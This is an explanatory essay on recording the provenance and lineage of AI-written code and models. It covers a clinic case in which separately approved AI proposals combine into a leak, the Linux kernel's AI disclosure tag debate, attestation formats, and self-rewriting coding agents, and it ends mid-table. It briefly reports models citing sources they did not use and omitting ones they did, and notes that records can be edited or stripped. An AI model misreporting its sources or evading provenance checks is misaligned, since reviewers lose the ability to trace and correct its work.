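# Provenance, Lineage and Combined Risk in AI-Generated Artifacts

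## AI proposals and how they are combined

AI systems now write code changes, configuration files, plans, datasets and parts of other AI models, and people or other programs accept many of these products and build on them. Provenance is the record of who or what made a product, when, and with which model, tools and inputs. Lineage is the graph that links a product to the earlier ones it was built from and the later ones built from it. Both are relevant to combined risk, which is the risk of a system assembled from many accepted products. Combined risk can differ a good deal from the risk estimated by assessing each part separately.

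### Basic terms

An artifact is anything an AI system produces that people or programs can store and reuse. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) uses a wider definition that also includes the objects AI software consumes. It separates symbolic artifacts, such as scripts and prompt templates, from trained artifacts, such as model weights. Reviewers can work out what a script does by reading it, but they can't do this with model weights, so they have to rely on tests and on records of how the weights were made.

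A proposal is an artifact that changes nothing until a person or a program accepts it. In software, a proposal is usually a pull request, which is a change to a codebase submitted for someone to merge. Once accepted, the artifact becomes a component, a part of a larger system. Joining components into that system is called composition.

Proposals can be combined side by side or in a chain. If two models write proposals A and B from a system's current state, S0, and the owner accepts both, then A and B are side by side, because neither model worked from the other's result. In a chain, B starts from S1, the state after A is applied, and the next proposal starts from S2, the state after B is applied.

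*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formalizes how an agent modifies itself. The agent's configuration at step t is A_t = (θ_t, Σ_t), where θ_t is the parameters of the underlying model and Σ_t is the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around it. An update rule takes the configurations so far and a signal from the agent's own work, and makes a lasting change that produces A_{t+1}. The agent's next round of work runs on A_{t+1}, including any flaws it has. A later update can undo an earlier one, but only if something prompts it to.

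Whether proposals are side by side or chained depends on how they were written. Two side-by-side components can still exchange data when the system runs.

### Risk, one proposal at a time

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but gives no formula for combining them. Multiplying the two is common, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €100,000 counts as an expected loss of €100. Many organisations instead use coarse labels such as "low" and "high".

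A risk assessment normally covers one proposal. For example, a reviewer reads the changed lines in a pull request and approves or rejects it. The reviewer should estimate R(P | S), the risk of adding proposal P to the system in state S. Even a careful reviewer can get this wrong, because S may have changed by the time P takes effect, or because the reviewer may judge P from the changed lines alone without looking at S.

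### The clinic example

The following case is invented, but each step in it is ordinary. An AI agent works on a clinic's appointment software, and over a few weeks the clinic receives these proposals.

| Proposal | Author | Change | Why the reviewer rates it "low" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P1 | The agent's first model | Writes patients' contact details to an internal shared folder every night | Only clinic staff can open the folder, and they can already see these details |
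| P2 | The same model, in a separate proposal | Sends the folder to an outside support firm every week | The folder holds only logs |
| P3 | Another model, starting from P2 | Sends the folder every hour | The clinic has already approved the transfer, and only the schedule changes |

The clinic accepts all three. After the first nightly run, the folder holds contact details, and every later transfer sends them to an outside firm. P1 and P2 are enough to cause the leak. P3 raises the number of transfers from one a week to 168 and shortens the time somebody has to notice the problem before data leaves the clinic.

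None of the reviewers made an obvious mistake about the proposal they read. P2's rating was correct for a folder of logs but became incorrect when P1 took effect. P3's reviewer could have found the leak by opening the folder, but a change from weekly to hourly gave them little reason to.

Recording the model behind each proposal would have shown only that P1 and P2 came from the same model. A link from P3 back to P2 would have shown where the hourly transfer came from. Neither record would have included the folder, which is where the harm arises.

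The combination also needs a rating, and three "low" labels cannot be added to produce one. Replacing them with numbers would help only partly, because the leak requires both P1 and P2 and so is not included in the separate figure for either.

### The shapes composition can take

Larger assemblies need a map. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, draw them as directed graphs. Each node is a component, in their analysis a model or a dataset, and an arrow runs from one node to another when someone used the first to produce the second. The node at the tail of an arrow is a parent of the node at its head. A node's ancestors are its parents, their parents and so on back. Hopkins and colleagues give three example diagrams:

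- A tool that reads text from images feeds a text extraction tool, which feeds a model that predicts the quality of job candidates, which feeds a hiring tool (v0 → v1 → v2 → v3). This is a plain line.
- A developer trains a base model v1 on a dataset v0, and then someone fine-tunes it, that is, trains it further, on a new dataset v3 to get v2. The parents of v2 are v1 and v3. Its ancestors are v0, v1 and v3.
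- A healthcare company makes a transcription model v3 from a pre-trained language model v0 and patient data from two unrelated hospitals, v1 and v2. Three arrows meet at one node.

In the clinic example, P2 → P3 is a short lineage. P1 is combined with them only in the assembled software, much as the two hospitals' data are combined only in the transcription model.

The graph also makes it possible to define what a developer cannot see. The maker of a component usually knows its parents and perhaps its grandparents, but rarely the whole graph. If the maker can see m steps back, Hopkins and colleagues call any interaction between ancestors more than m steps back "hidden". In the second diagram, suppose the fine-tuning data v3 partly came from the original dataset v0 and the developer of v2 does not know this. The finished model may then be overconfident on the overlapping data, and its developer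 has no reason to check for that.

Looking further back would not have saved the clinic. Nobody used P1 to make P2, so P1 is not an ancestor of P3 at any distance. The link appears only in a graph that includes the folder as a node, with arrows for the data going in and coming out. Cesarano and Monperrus use separate graphs for which software uses which and which artifact came from which. P1 and P2 both use the folder, so a usage graph could show the link that a derivation graph would miss, if somebody had recorded the folder in it. But Cesarano and Monperrus describe AI systems as full of undeclared couplings, such as a search index's dependence on the model that encoded its documents, which ordinary dependency management tools do not track or enforce.

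These graphs are also large. For a reference system of 48 open-source projects, Cesarano and Monperrus counted 4,664 direct dependencies, which pulled in 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code in total.

Some joins are harder to take apart than others. A clinic engineer can read P1 as a separate change and remove it, but fine-tuning blends its inputs. Hopkins and colleagues compare the result to a soup, because it is hard to tell from the finished model v2 alone which ancestors gave it which behaviour. A graph can also loop, as when a company uses a language model to write articles, a crawler collects them, and the developer trains the next version of the model on the collection.

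The length and width of the graph also affect the information that travels along it. Hopkins and colleagues consider a developer who must explain a hiring decision but can probe only its own model, so it has to combine its own explanation with those from its suppliers, each of which contains some error. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the error in the final explanation can grow exponentially with the number of steps. They also simulated trees of small neural networks on synthetic data, with 50 trials and 100 inputs in each. The combined explanations moved further from the true end-to-end ones as the trees became deeper and wider. They acknowledge that the training set-up was not realistic, so the direction of the result is more useful than its size.

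### How many proposals there are

A reviewer with three proposals a month might well remember the folder. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how the number of proposals per reviewer has changed. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI.

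Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. The main estimate of the gain from adopting and using AI tools is 1.46 times, so AI accounts for only part of the rise. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

Review did not keep up with total volume, which grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed roughly flat, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers revert a faulty change only if somebody notices the fault,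 and the clinic's software would have kept running without an error message. He and colleagues treat this company as an upper bound because it was keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports similar pressure. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic measured this itself, as the share of merged lines it could attribute to Claude, and considers the figure conservative because its attribution has gaps. It also calls human code review a new bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before it can merge. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. That is useful,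 but the reviewer would have missed the rest, and it also examines only one change at a time.

Other organisations use AI less for coding. Fortune (2026) cites a study in *Science* which estimated that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions by US programmers on GitHub, the main platform for hosting code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter and found traceable AI use in 17% of them by the end of the study period. The true share is probably higher, since not all AI use leaves a trace.

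It is less clear whether reviewers look less carefully at a change because AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits* found that AI pull requests got a human review less often, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. A study by He and colleagues likewise found no difference in human review between AI-authored and other pull requests when comparing work by the same author in the same month. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests by humans working with AI had no review or comment from anyone except their creator. Contributors with little ownership of the codebase got their AI-assisted work merged faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. I would not attribute all of this to the AI label, but limited review is common wherever the volume is high.

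As the number of proposals grows, the number of possible pairs also grows, and it grows faster. Among 21 proposals there are 210 possible pairs, and among 44 there are 946. At the company that He and colleagues studied, 3.1 times as many pull requests means about 9.6 times as many pairs, or more than six times as many per reviewer. Most pairs are unrelated and don't need to be checked, but someone needs a way to find the few that touch the same folder.

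## Provenance: recording where a proposal came from

A provenance record is a written account of an artifact's history, and it can be missing, incomplete or false. For P1, the clinic's nightly export of contact details, a good record would include the agent's model and version, the request the agent received, the code it started from and when it did the work.

*Corporate Linux* (LPAR blog, 2026) quotes US Copyright Office guidance that people who use AI in a work may claim copyright in their own contributions. A record that a model wrote P1 would help the clinic follow that rule, but it would not make anyone the author.

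Provenance also does not settle who is responsible. Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit their code. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line. A person has to add it, and that person takes full responsibility for the contribution, including any code a model wrote.

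Integrity means that a file has not changed since some earlier moment. The usual check is a hash, a short value computed from the file's contents that almost certainly changes if anyone edits the file. The clinic could store a hash of P1 and still not know who wrote it. Quality is separate from both provenance and integrity. Even if P1's record were complete and true and the file intact, the change would still put contact details in a folder that P2 sends to an outside firm.

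### P1 in the W3C PROV model

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published a general model of provenance called PROV in 2013. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed features, such as a file, a prompt or one version of a codebase. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, so the clinic's engineer and the AI system are both agents.

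Here is P1's record in a simplified version of PROV's text notation, with invented times:

```
entity(P1)
entity(S0)
entity(request)
activity(session1, start 2026-03-02 10:00, end 10:12)
agent(model1, type software)
agent(engineer, type person)

used(session1, S0)
used(session1, request)
wasGeneratedBy(P1, session1)
wasAssociatedWith(session1, model1)
actedOnBehalfOf(model1, engineer)
wasAttributedTo(P1, model1)
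```

During session1, the model used the existing code (S0) and the engineer's request, and generated P1. The `actedOnBehalfOf` line records that the engineer delegated the work. A court might consider that line, but it is not a finding of liability.

The clinic needs to record its acceptance of P1 as a second activity, which used P1 and S0, generated the new state S1, and had a reviewer as its agent. If the clinic merges the two activities, it can no longer tell who wrote the change and who accepted it.

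PROV is deliberately general. It has no standard field for a model version or a range of lines, so two tools that add their own fields may choose incompatible ones. It also treats P1 as a single thing unless somebody splits it up. If a model wrote 30 of P1's 50 lines and the engineer wrote the other 20, the record above is wrong for the engineer's lines.

### The kernel's Assisted-by tag

Kernel developers email their changes, called patches, to maintainers, who each decide what goes into one part of the kernel. Every patch has a message, which the version control system, git, keeps permanently with the change. A tag is a labelled line at the end of the message.

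Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation and writes for the Linux news site LWN, traced the debate over AI patches to a June 2025 talk by the kernel developer Sasha Levin, in an LWN article that August (Corbet, 2025). Levin then wrote a patch adding a document on AI coding assistants, and by March 2026 Corbet could write that the project required disclosure. The tag had this form:

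`Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]`

AGENT_NAME was the AI tool, and MODEL_VERSION was the specific model behind it. The optional fields at the end were for specialised analysis programs such as coccinelle and sparse. Contributors did not have to list everyday tools such as editors and compilers. The documentation's example was `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`.

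The tag covers a whole patch and has no place for the prompt, the lines concerned or the model's share of the work. It also accepts almost any text. In March 2026, a developer on the kernel mailing list searched the development tree and found `Claude:claude-opus-4-6`, but also `unnamed:deepseek-v3.2` and `gkh_clanker_2000`. A proposed automatic check would have tested only that the space for the agent and model was not empty.

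### Agent Trace, field by field

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published a more detailed format in January 2026. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) describes a record that a coding tool can write as it works. These are its main fields, with invented values for P1:

| Field | What it holds | Value for P1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contributor type | `human`, `ai`, `mixed` or `unknown` | `ai` |
| Model identifier | The provider and model name | `provider/model-1` |
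| Line range | The first and last line of the contribution | 12 to 61 |
| Content hash | A hash of the text in that range | `murmur3:4be07c19` |
| Conversation link | A web address for the exchange that produced the code | The agent's session |
| Revision | The version control system's identifier for the change | The commit that added P1 |

Line numbers refer to the file at the recorded revision. To find out who wrote a line in the current file, a developer uses git to find the commit that last changed it, looks up the trace for that commit and file, and finds the range that contained the line at that revision.

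This lookup fails if the commit's identifier has changed. Git computes the identifier from the commit's contents and history, so a developer who reorders or combines commits before merging them gets new identifiers, and the trace still points to the old ones. Cursor leaves each implementation to handle these cases. The content hash is another way to find the text, because the same text has the same hash wherever it moves, but editing a single character in the range breaks the match.

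The record links to the conversation because the full exchange is often too long to store beside the code. Cognition, another maker of coding agents, supports the format, and its post *Agent Trace* (2026) adds that the link keeps personal and other sensitive information out of the trace store. But this leaves the most informative part of the record on a vendor's server. If the vendor deletes the conversation, the clinic would still have the line numbers but not the request that led to P1.

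A valid record can contain much less than the table above lists. The only required top-level fields are the version, an identifier, a timestamp and the list of files. Cursor's smallest example marks lines 1 to 50 of a file as AI-written, with no model, revision or conversation. The format is also unfinished, and in November 2026 Cursor still listed it as a request for comments. Its schema accepts only two-part version numbers such as "1.0", but the example records use "0.1.0", so a strict validator would reject them.

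Cursor excludes legal ownership, training data and code quality from the format's goals. The schema also has no signature field, so anyone who can edit the stored record can change it without leaving a trace.

### Declared, logged and attested evidence

Provenance records can have the same fields and deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on who wrote them and how.

| Evidence | Example for P1 | What it supports | What it leaves open |
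| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declared by the submitter | The engineer types an Assisted-by tag | The submitter made this claim | Whether the claim is true, and what other contributors left out |
| Logged by the tool | The coding agent writes a trace as it edits | The tool observed these edits | Work outside the tool, and later changes to the log |
| Cryptographically attested | A service signs a statement that includes P1's hash | The signer made this statement about exactly this file | Whether the statement was true when the service signed it |

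A declaration takes almost no effort and works with any tool, but it depends on the submitter's knowledge and honesty. A log doesn't rely on the submitter's memory. For example, the coding agent Crush writes the kernel's tag itself, and in May 2026 Andrey Nering (2026) corrected its output to the form `Assisted-by: Crush:kimi-k2.6`. But someone reading the git history can't tell whether a person or a program wrote that line, so a log loses much of its advantage over a declaration once it is plain text in a commit message.

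Attestation adds a signature. In-toto, an open framework for securing software supply chains, defines a common format for signed statements. Each statement has a subject (the artifact and its hash), a type of claim, and the claim itself. Anyone with the signer's public key can check that neither the statement nor the artifact has changed. This works only if the hash is strong. The sample content hashes in Agent Trace have only 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possible values, which is enough to find code that has moved but not to stop someone from making altered code match.

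SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what a provenance statement about a software build should contain and how far to trust it. Build Level 1 requires only that provenance exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key inaccessible to the build's own steps, so a malicious script in the project cannot forge the record.

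Sigstore makes signing easier because developers have no long-term key to lose. A developer or an automated process logs in with an existing identity and receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. Sigstore records the signature in a public log that people can add to but can't alter without detection.

For the clinic, SLSA build provenance could prove that a particular service built the released software from the commit that contains P1. It would not prove that a model wrote the commit, because the build starts after the commit is written. Someone who can observe the model at work, such as the company that runs it, would have to sign that claim. If the agent instead writes a trace on the engineer's laptop and the clinic signs it an hour later, the signature protects the trace only from then on, and the engineer could have edited it during that hour.

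Attestation also lets a program refuse any artifact that lacks a valid statement, whereas leaving out a voluntary tag usually has no consequence.

### The dispute over naming the model

On July 1, 2026, Christian Brauner (2026), a kernel maintainer, proposed a patch titled *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, which would reduce the tag to `Assisted-by: LLM` (large language model). He would have preferred no disclosure rule. The next day Jeff Layton sent a patch to remove the requirement, though he later wrote that he had no strong preference and mainly wanted to know what the tag was for.

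Brauner's sharpest complaint was that the kernel's permanent history had become free advertising for AI companies and their proprietary products. Even supporters of the tag conceded this point. Lorenzo Stoakes agreed that the model name should go, and Greg Kroah-Hartman told people to make up a name, since he only wanted a signal that someone had used an LLM. Mauro Carvalho Chehab (2026) quotes a message in which Theodore Ts'o pointed out that some developers use unreleased models whose names are not public.

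These are good reasons to keep brand names out of commit messages, but weaker reasons not to record the model anywhere. Contributors could use a neutral code and keep the key in a separate file, or name the model when they submit the patch and leave it out of the permanent history. Laurent Pinchart (2026) raised a version of the second option, a "non-advertising" tag that maintainers would not merge.

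The next premise is that the name carries little information. Brauner asked whether anybody planned to do more with it than publish statistics. Mark Brown (2026) recalled that reviewers were supposed to use it when judging patches, but he doubted that the differences they saw came from the tools rather than their users' skill. A year earlier, in a thread that Levin (2025) joined, one developer noted that the project never recorded the exact versions of its older code-analysis tools. I think this premise is mostly right for a reviewer with the patch open, because they can read the code itself.

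The model's name is more useful after someone finds a flaw. If a model turns out to mishandle file permissions, the people who accepted its work need a list of everything it wrote. Changes by one model may also share errors, which would affect the total risk, so a clinic that finds a fault in P1 has a reason to recheck P2. In the kernel dispute, Stoakes argued that even incomplete tags help trace patches that cause bugs and compare bug rates with and without LLMs. A plain "LLM" tag supports that comparison but does not identify the model.

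How much the name would have helped depends on whether Brauner's remaining premise is right, that most people outside the core group do not disclose their AI use. Corbet counted 706 tagged commits in the first test release of kernel 7.2, about 5% of the total. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that LWN found the tag on 1,884 of 18,533 changes in the next cycle, or about 10%. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use LLMs.

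Suppose AI tools helped with half of those 18,533 changes, and a fifth of that half came from one faulty model. About 1,853 changes would then need checking. If every model's users were equally likely to add the tag, about 377 of the affected changes would have one. A search by model name would return just those 377, while a search for "LLM" would return all 1,884 tagged changes and leave developers to work out which came from the faulty model. Naming the model would therefore cut the checking by four fifths, but both searches would miss the other 1,476 or so affected changes.

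Where almost every change has an AI label, as at the company that He and colleagues studied, an AI label alone would barely narrow a search, and most of the narrowing would come from a model name.

Stoakes objected that people break every rule to some extent, and that tagging some patches still makes those patches easier to handle. Kroah-Hartman's answer, quoted in a reply by Layton (2026), was to get more people to comply. Corbet thought the project should either enforce the rule or drop it. But another participant argued that enforcement was impossible, because a contributor can deny using AI and nobody can prove otherwise.

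When Corbet (2026) reposted Brauner's patch on July 22, he reported that at least one maintainer was stripping Assisted-by tags from submitted patches before applying them, and asked whether the shorter wording would end the practice. In the history, a patch stripped this way looks the same as one whose author never used AI or never disclosed it.

### The wording now in force

The kernel no longer requires the tag. Its rule went through three versions in 2026:

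| When | What the document asked for |
| --- | --- |
| First half of 2026 | `Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION`, plus optional analysis tools |
| By early September | `Assisted-by: LLM`, plus optional analysis tools |
| By early November | No Assisted-by tag |

Brauner's wording reached the kernel documentation but did not last long. On October 8, about 30 senior developers at the Maintainers Summit in Prague agreed to retire the tag, and Levin posted a patch to remove it the next day. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) described the change as almost certain to proceed. By early November, the documentation no longer included the section on attribution or the instruction that AI assistants add the tag to their bug fixes. The ban on AI sign-offs remains, as does the human submitter's duty to review all AI-generated code.

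Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. The suggestion at the summit was to explain this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. The kernel's separate guidelines on tool-generated content also call for disclosure, and Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported that the guidelines would not change.

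A cover letter is useful to the reviewer because it has room to explain what the model did, but it is a poor basis for a recall because it is free text outside the git history. The blogger at LPAR complains that if the kernel gets worse, nobody will easily be able to tell whether LLM-generated code caused it. The criticism is fair, but this was already hard to tell when only a tenth of changes had tags.

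### Hard cases

The categories start to fail with mixed work. Suppose a model writes a 40-line function and an engineer then rewrites lines 21 to 40. Git attributes the first half to the model's commit and the second half to the engineer's, which is correct for the text. But the engineer may have kept the model's basic design, such as the choice to put contact details in a shared folder. If the clinic later searches for that model's work line by line, it will miss the second half of the function. It is safer to record the edited half as `mixed` and keep the model identifier, which Agent Trace allows.

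Now suppose the engineer writes the 40 lines and a model renames the variables in all of them. Git attributes every line to the model's commit, so anyone comparing bug rates would count a security flaw that the engineer introduced against the model. The Agent Trace label available is again `mixed`, which Cursor defines as either human-edited AI output or AI-edited human code. To tell which happened, the clinic needs both versions of the code and a lineage record linking them.

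Tools can also attribute too much code to the model. Many coding agents change a few lines by replacing a whole block. If an agent replaces 40 lines to alter 3, and the tool logs the whole replacement, the tool attributes 37 lines to the model that the model only copied. For a related case, in which an agent runs a script that writes code, Cursor suggests saving the files before and after and comparing them. The same comparison here would mark only the 3 altered lines as AI-written. The tool should compare the files before any formatter runs, because reformatting the whole file can make other lines look changed.

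The origin of code pasted from a chat window is harder to record, because the coding tool detects only that text was added to a file. If the tool records `human` by default, the record is false, and signing it would preserve the mistake. The tool should record `unknown` instead, and the clinic should treat code with no record as `unknown` too, so that it isn't mistaken for human-written code.

On the kernel list, one developer also asked how much help from an LLM warrants a tag, and gave examples ranging from a patch generated in a single attempt to one whose author had carefully reviewed the model's work. Others asked whether an LLM that only reviews a patch should get a tag. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested recording the kind of help instead, as in `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`. For P1, "design" would be the useful word, since the trouble began with the choice of folder.

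## Lineage: recording what a proposal was built on

P1's provenance record lists the existing code (S0) and the engineer's request as its inputs. Joining the records of many artifacts produces a lineage graph, in which each artifact is a node and an arrow runs from each input to the artifact made from it. If every version of an artifact has its own node, the arrows can't form a loop, because nobody can build on a version that doesn't exist yet.

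### The clinic's lineage graph

Suppose the agent's first model wrote both P1 and P2 from S0, before the clinic had accepted either, and another model later wrote P3 from P2:

```
S0 → P1
S0 → P2 → P3
```

P1 and P2 are siblings because they have the same parent, S0. P3 is a child of P2 and a descendant of both P2 and S0. S0 is a common ancestor of all three proposals.

The clinic can follow the arrows in either direction. If the hourly transfer causes trouble, an engineer can go back from P3 to P2 to find out why the transfer exists. If the clinic withdraws P2, an engineer can go forward from it to find the work to recheck. Here that is only P3, which would set the schedule for a transfer that no longer happens. Cesarano and Monperrus call this property traceability, meaning that people can list and verify all of an artifact's ancestors and descendants.

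The leak doesn't appear in this graph. The common parent of P1 and P2 is only weak evidence of it, because any two proposals written from the same code have a common parent.

Adding the accepted versions of the software as nodes connects P1 and P2, but doesn't show that they share a folder. The clinic makes S1 from S0 and P1, and then S2 from S1 and P2, so both proposals are ancestors of S2. Every other pair of proposals the clinic has accepted is connected in the same way, whether or not they share a folder.

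Git's history has a related weakness because a commit's parent is the commit before it. If the model had written P2 after the clinic accepted P1, git would list P1 as an ancestor of P2 even if the model had never opened P1's code.

The clinic also needs a record of what runs together. For these proposals, three lines would do:

```
P1 writes to the folder
P2 sends the folder outside
P3 sets the schedule for P2's transfer
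```

A program could find the folder by searching such lines for anything that one component writes and another sends outside. This works only if the record is detailed enough. A line stating that the clinic's software uses file storage would be true but too vague to help.

Lineage is the right record for tracing a flaw from an artifact to its descendants, but combined risk also depends on what components share when they run, whether or not they are related.

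### Three kinds of lineage

People use "lineage" for several different records. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens*, propose a data model for AI systems that work in many steps, and they distinguish three kinds:

| Kind | What it records | Question it answers | Example for P2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt lineage | The instructions and conversation before a model's response | What text led to this? | The engineer's request and the agent's conversation |
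| Execution lineage | The steps that ran, their inputs, and which earlier work they reused | What computation ran? | The agent's session and the version of the code it loaded |
| Artifact lineage | The products that people or programs stored, used and replaced | What exists now, what did it replace, and what depends on it? | P2's transfer is in use, but P3 has replaced its schedule |

Artifact lineage differs most from ordinary provenance because it records which artifacts are current as well as what happened. Rosen and Rosen label each update as additive or superseding. An additive artifact, such as a new research note, joins the existing ones. A superseding artifact replaces an earlier one, which stays in the history but is no longer current. Artifact lineage therefore links an artifact to at least four things: the step that produced it, the later steps that used it, the artifacts it replaced,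 and the artifacts that replaced it.

Their main example is an AI system that writes a policy memo on telehealth. The system stores its evidence, decision criteria, implementation plan, recommendation and memo as separate artifacts. When a new constraint requires the first year to be budget neutral, the system replaces version 1 of the criteria with version 2, traces which artifacts depend on them, and regenerates the plan, recommendation and memo. It leaves the evidence unchanged because it did not depend on the criteria. If the system had kept only the conversation and the finished memo, it could have added a sentence about the budget while an outdated plan stayed in use.

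The clinic could apply this method to its reviews. P2's reviewer assumed that the folder held only logs. If the clinic had stored this assumption as an artifact and linked P2's "low" rating to it, replacing the assumption would have marked the rating as out of date. But a person or program would still have had to notice that P1 contradicted the assumption, and P1's ancestry gave them no reason to check.

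Storing every intermediate product would create a lot of clutter. Rosen and Rosen suggest keeping the ones that people are likely to reuse, review or revise. These would include the assumption about the folder but not a formatting draft.

### Why AI lineage is harder than a software build

A software build also has a lineage, which links the finished program to its source files, compiler and libraries. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that this lineage is easier to handle because each build step has a single parent and always gives the same result. The first reason is doubtful, since most programs combine many files and libraries, but the second is much stronger.

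When a build is reproducible, anyone can repeat it with the same source and environment and get an identical file, bit for bit. Repeating the build checks how the file was made as well as the file itself. Model training can't be checked this way, because two runs with the same data and settings produce different weights. Small variations in how the hardware orders and rounds its calculations add up over millions of steps. If an auditor retrains a model and gets a different hash, the mismatch is not evidence of tampering. The auditor has to rely on whoever recorded the training run, and a signed attestation protects that record without making the run repeatable.

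The record of a training run also needs more than a list of inputs. Cesarano and Monperrus would include the training settings, the hardware layout and the policy decisions that determined which candidate model reached users. Suppose a company raises the passing score on a safety test from 80 to 85, so its second-choice model ships instead of its first. Neither model has changed, so a graph of data and weights alone would not explain why the product is different.

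Some AI artifacts have several parents, sometimes of different kinds. A distilled model learns to imitate a teacher model, so its parents include both the teacher and the dataset used for the imitation. A merged model combines the weights of several models, each of which is a parent. Someone tracing a fault in such an artifact has to check every parent and that parent's own ancestors.

Other inputs come together only at run time. A question-answering system may search a document index, insert the results into a prompt, send the prompt to a model and filter the response. Cesarano and Monperrus describe such a system whose answers get worse over two weeks in which its operators rebuild the index, tighten the filter and edit the prompt, though speed and error rates look normal. To find the cause, the operators would need each response to carry identifiers for the versions of the model, prompt,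 index, filter and settings behind it. A model's name is not enough, because operators often compress a model to run it more cheaply and keep its original name, even though the compressed version can behave differently.

Incomplete lineage can make it harder to withdraw models trained on harmful data. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 items of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images. Developers had used this dataset to train the image generator Stable Diffusion and other models. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could automate the withdrawal because no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it. Better tools would solve only part of the problem, since companies may choose not to disclose their training data in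 order to protect trade secrets, comply with licences or avoid liability.

A graph based on a system's design will also omit links that its designers never intended, such as messages between agents that were supposed to work separately.

### Named sources and influential sources

Even a complete log of a model's inputs doesn't show which ones affected the output. The model can cite a document that made little difference, or use one it never cites.

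In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) measured answer accuracy and citation accuracy separately. They gave a small language model 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark on which a correct answer usually requires facts from more than one document. For each question, their system retrieved ten documents, and the model could cite two. The model answered 53.53% of the questions correctly. Its citations had a mean score of 71.55% for matching the benchmark's list of supporting documents, so it often cited the right documents and still got the answer wrong.

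To measure influence, Faizan and Alharthi removed one document, ran the model again and compared the two outputs. Their score for a document is

φ = 0.8 × Δa + 0.2 × Δc

where Δa is the change in the answer's wording and Δc is the change in the set of citations. Both run from 0 (no change) to 1 (nothing in common). If the two answers contain ten distinct words between them and share six, then Δa is 0.4. If the citations stay the same, φ is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

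They worked through one question in detail: whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited exactly the two documents that the benchmark lists. The ten documents fell into these groups:

| | Influence at or above the threshold | Influence below the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cited | 1 ("used") | 1 ("hallucinated citation") |
| Not cited | 7 ("uncited influential") | 1 ("low influence") |

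The scores are too weak to show that the model barely used one of its two cited sources and hid seven others. The mean score across the ten documents was 0.97, and no score can exceed 1, so even the lowest must have been about 0.65 or more. The threshold was the median of the ten scores, subject to a minimum, so a document below it only had less influence than most of the others. A mean of 0.97 also requires an average Δa of at least 0.96, so removing almost any document changed nearly all the words in the answer. The score may therefore reflect rewording more than a change in the model's reasoning.

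A document can have an effect and still get a low score. Removing it might reduce the model's probability for its preferred word from 90% to 60% without changing the answer, and the score would then be zero.

The influence results also cover only this example. Faizan and Alharthi turned off the removal test for the full set of 7,405 questions because, with ten documents, it requires about eleven runs per question. Their experiment shows that citations and influence can be measured separately, but it doesn't estimate how often they diverge.

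For a recall, the clinic should start with everything the agent received. If a document turns out to contain bad security advice, engineers should recheck every proposal from a session that loaded it, even those that don't cite it. This will produce some false alarms, and removal tests could then help rank the proposals.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a research system in which coding agents repeatedly rewrite their own code. It began with one agent that could run commands and edit whole files. Over 80 rounds, it grew a tree of modified agents, each built on an earlier one. The weights of the underlying language models (θ in the notation of Ren and colleagues) stayed fixed, and only the code and prompts around the models (Σ) changed.

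Each round starts with the choice of a parent. The system gives every agent i a weight based on α_i, its score on a coding benchmark, and n_i, the number of its children that can still edit code:

w_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α_i − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n_i)

The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents with few working children. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total for all eligible agents. Agents with a perfect score are not eligible. Here is how this works for three invented agents:

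| Agent | Benchmark score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
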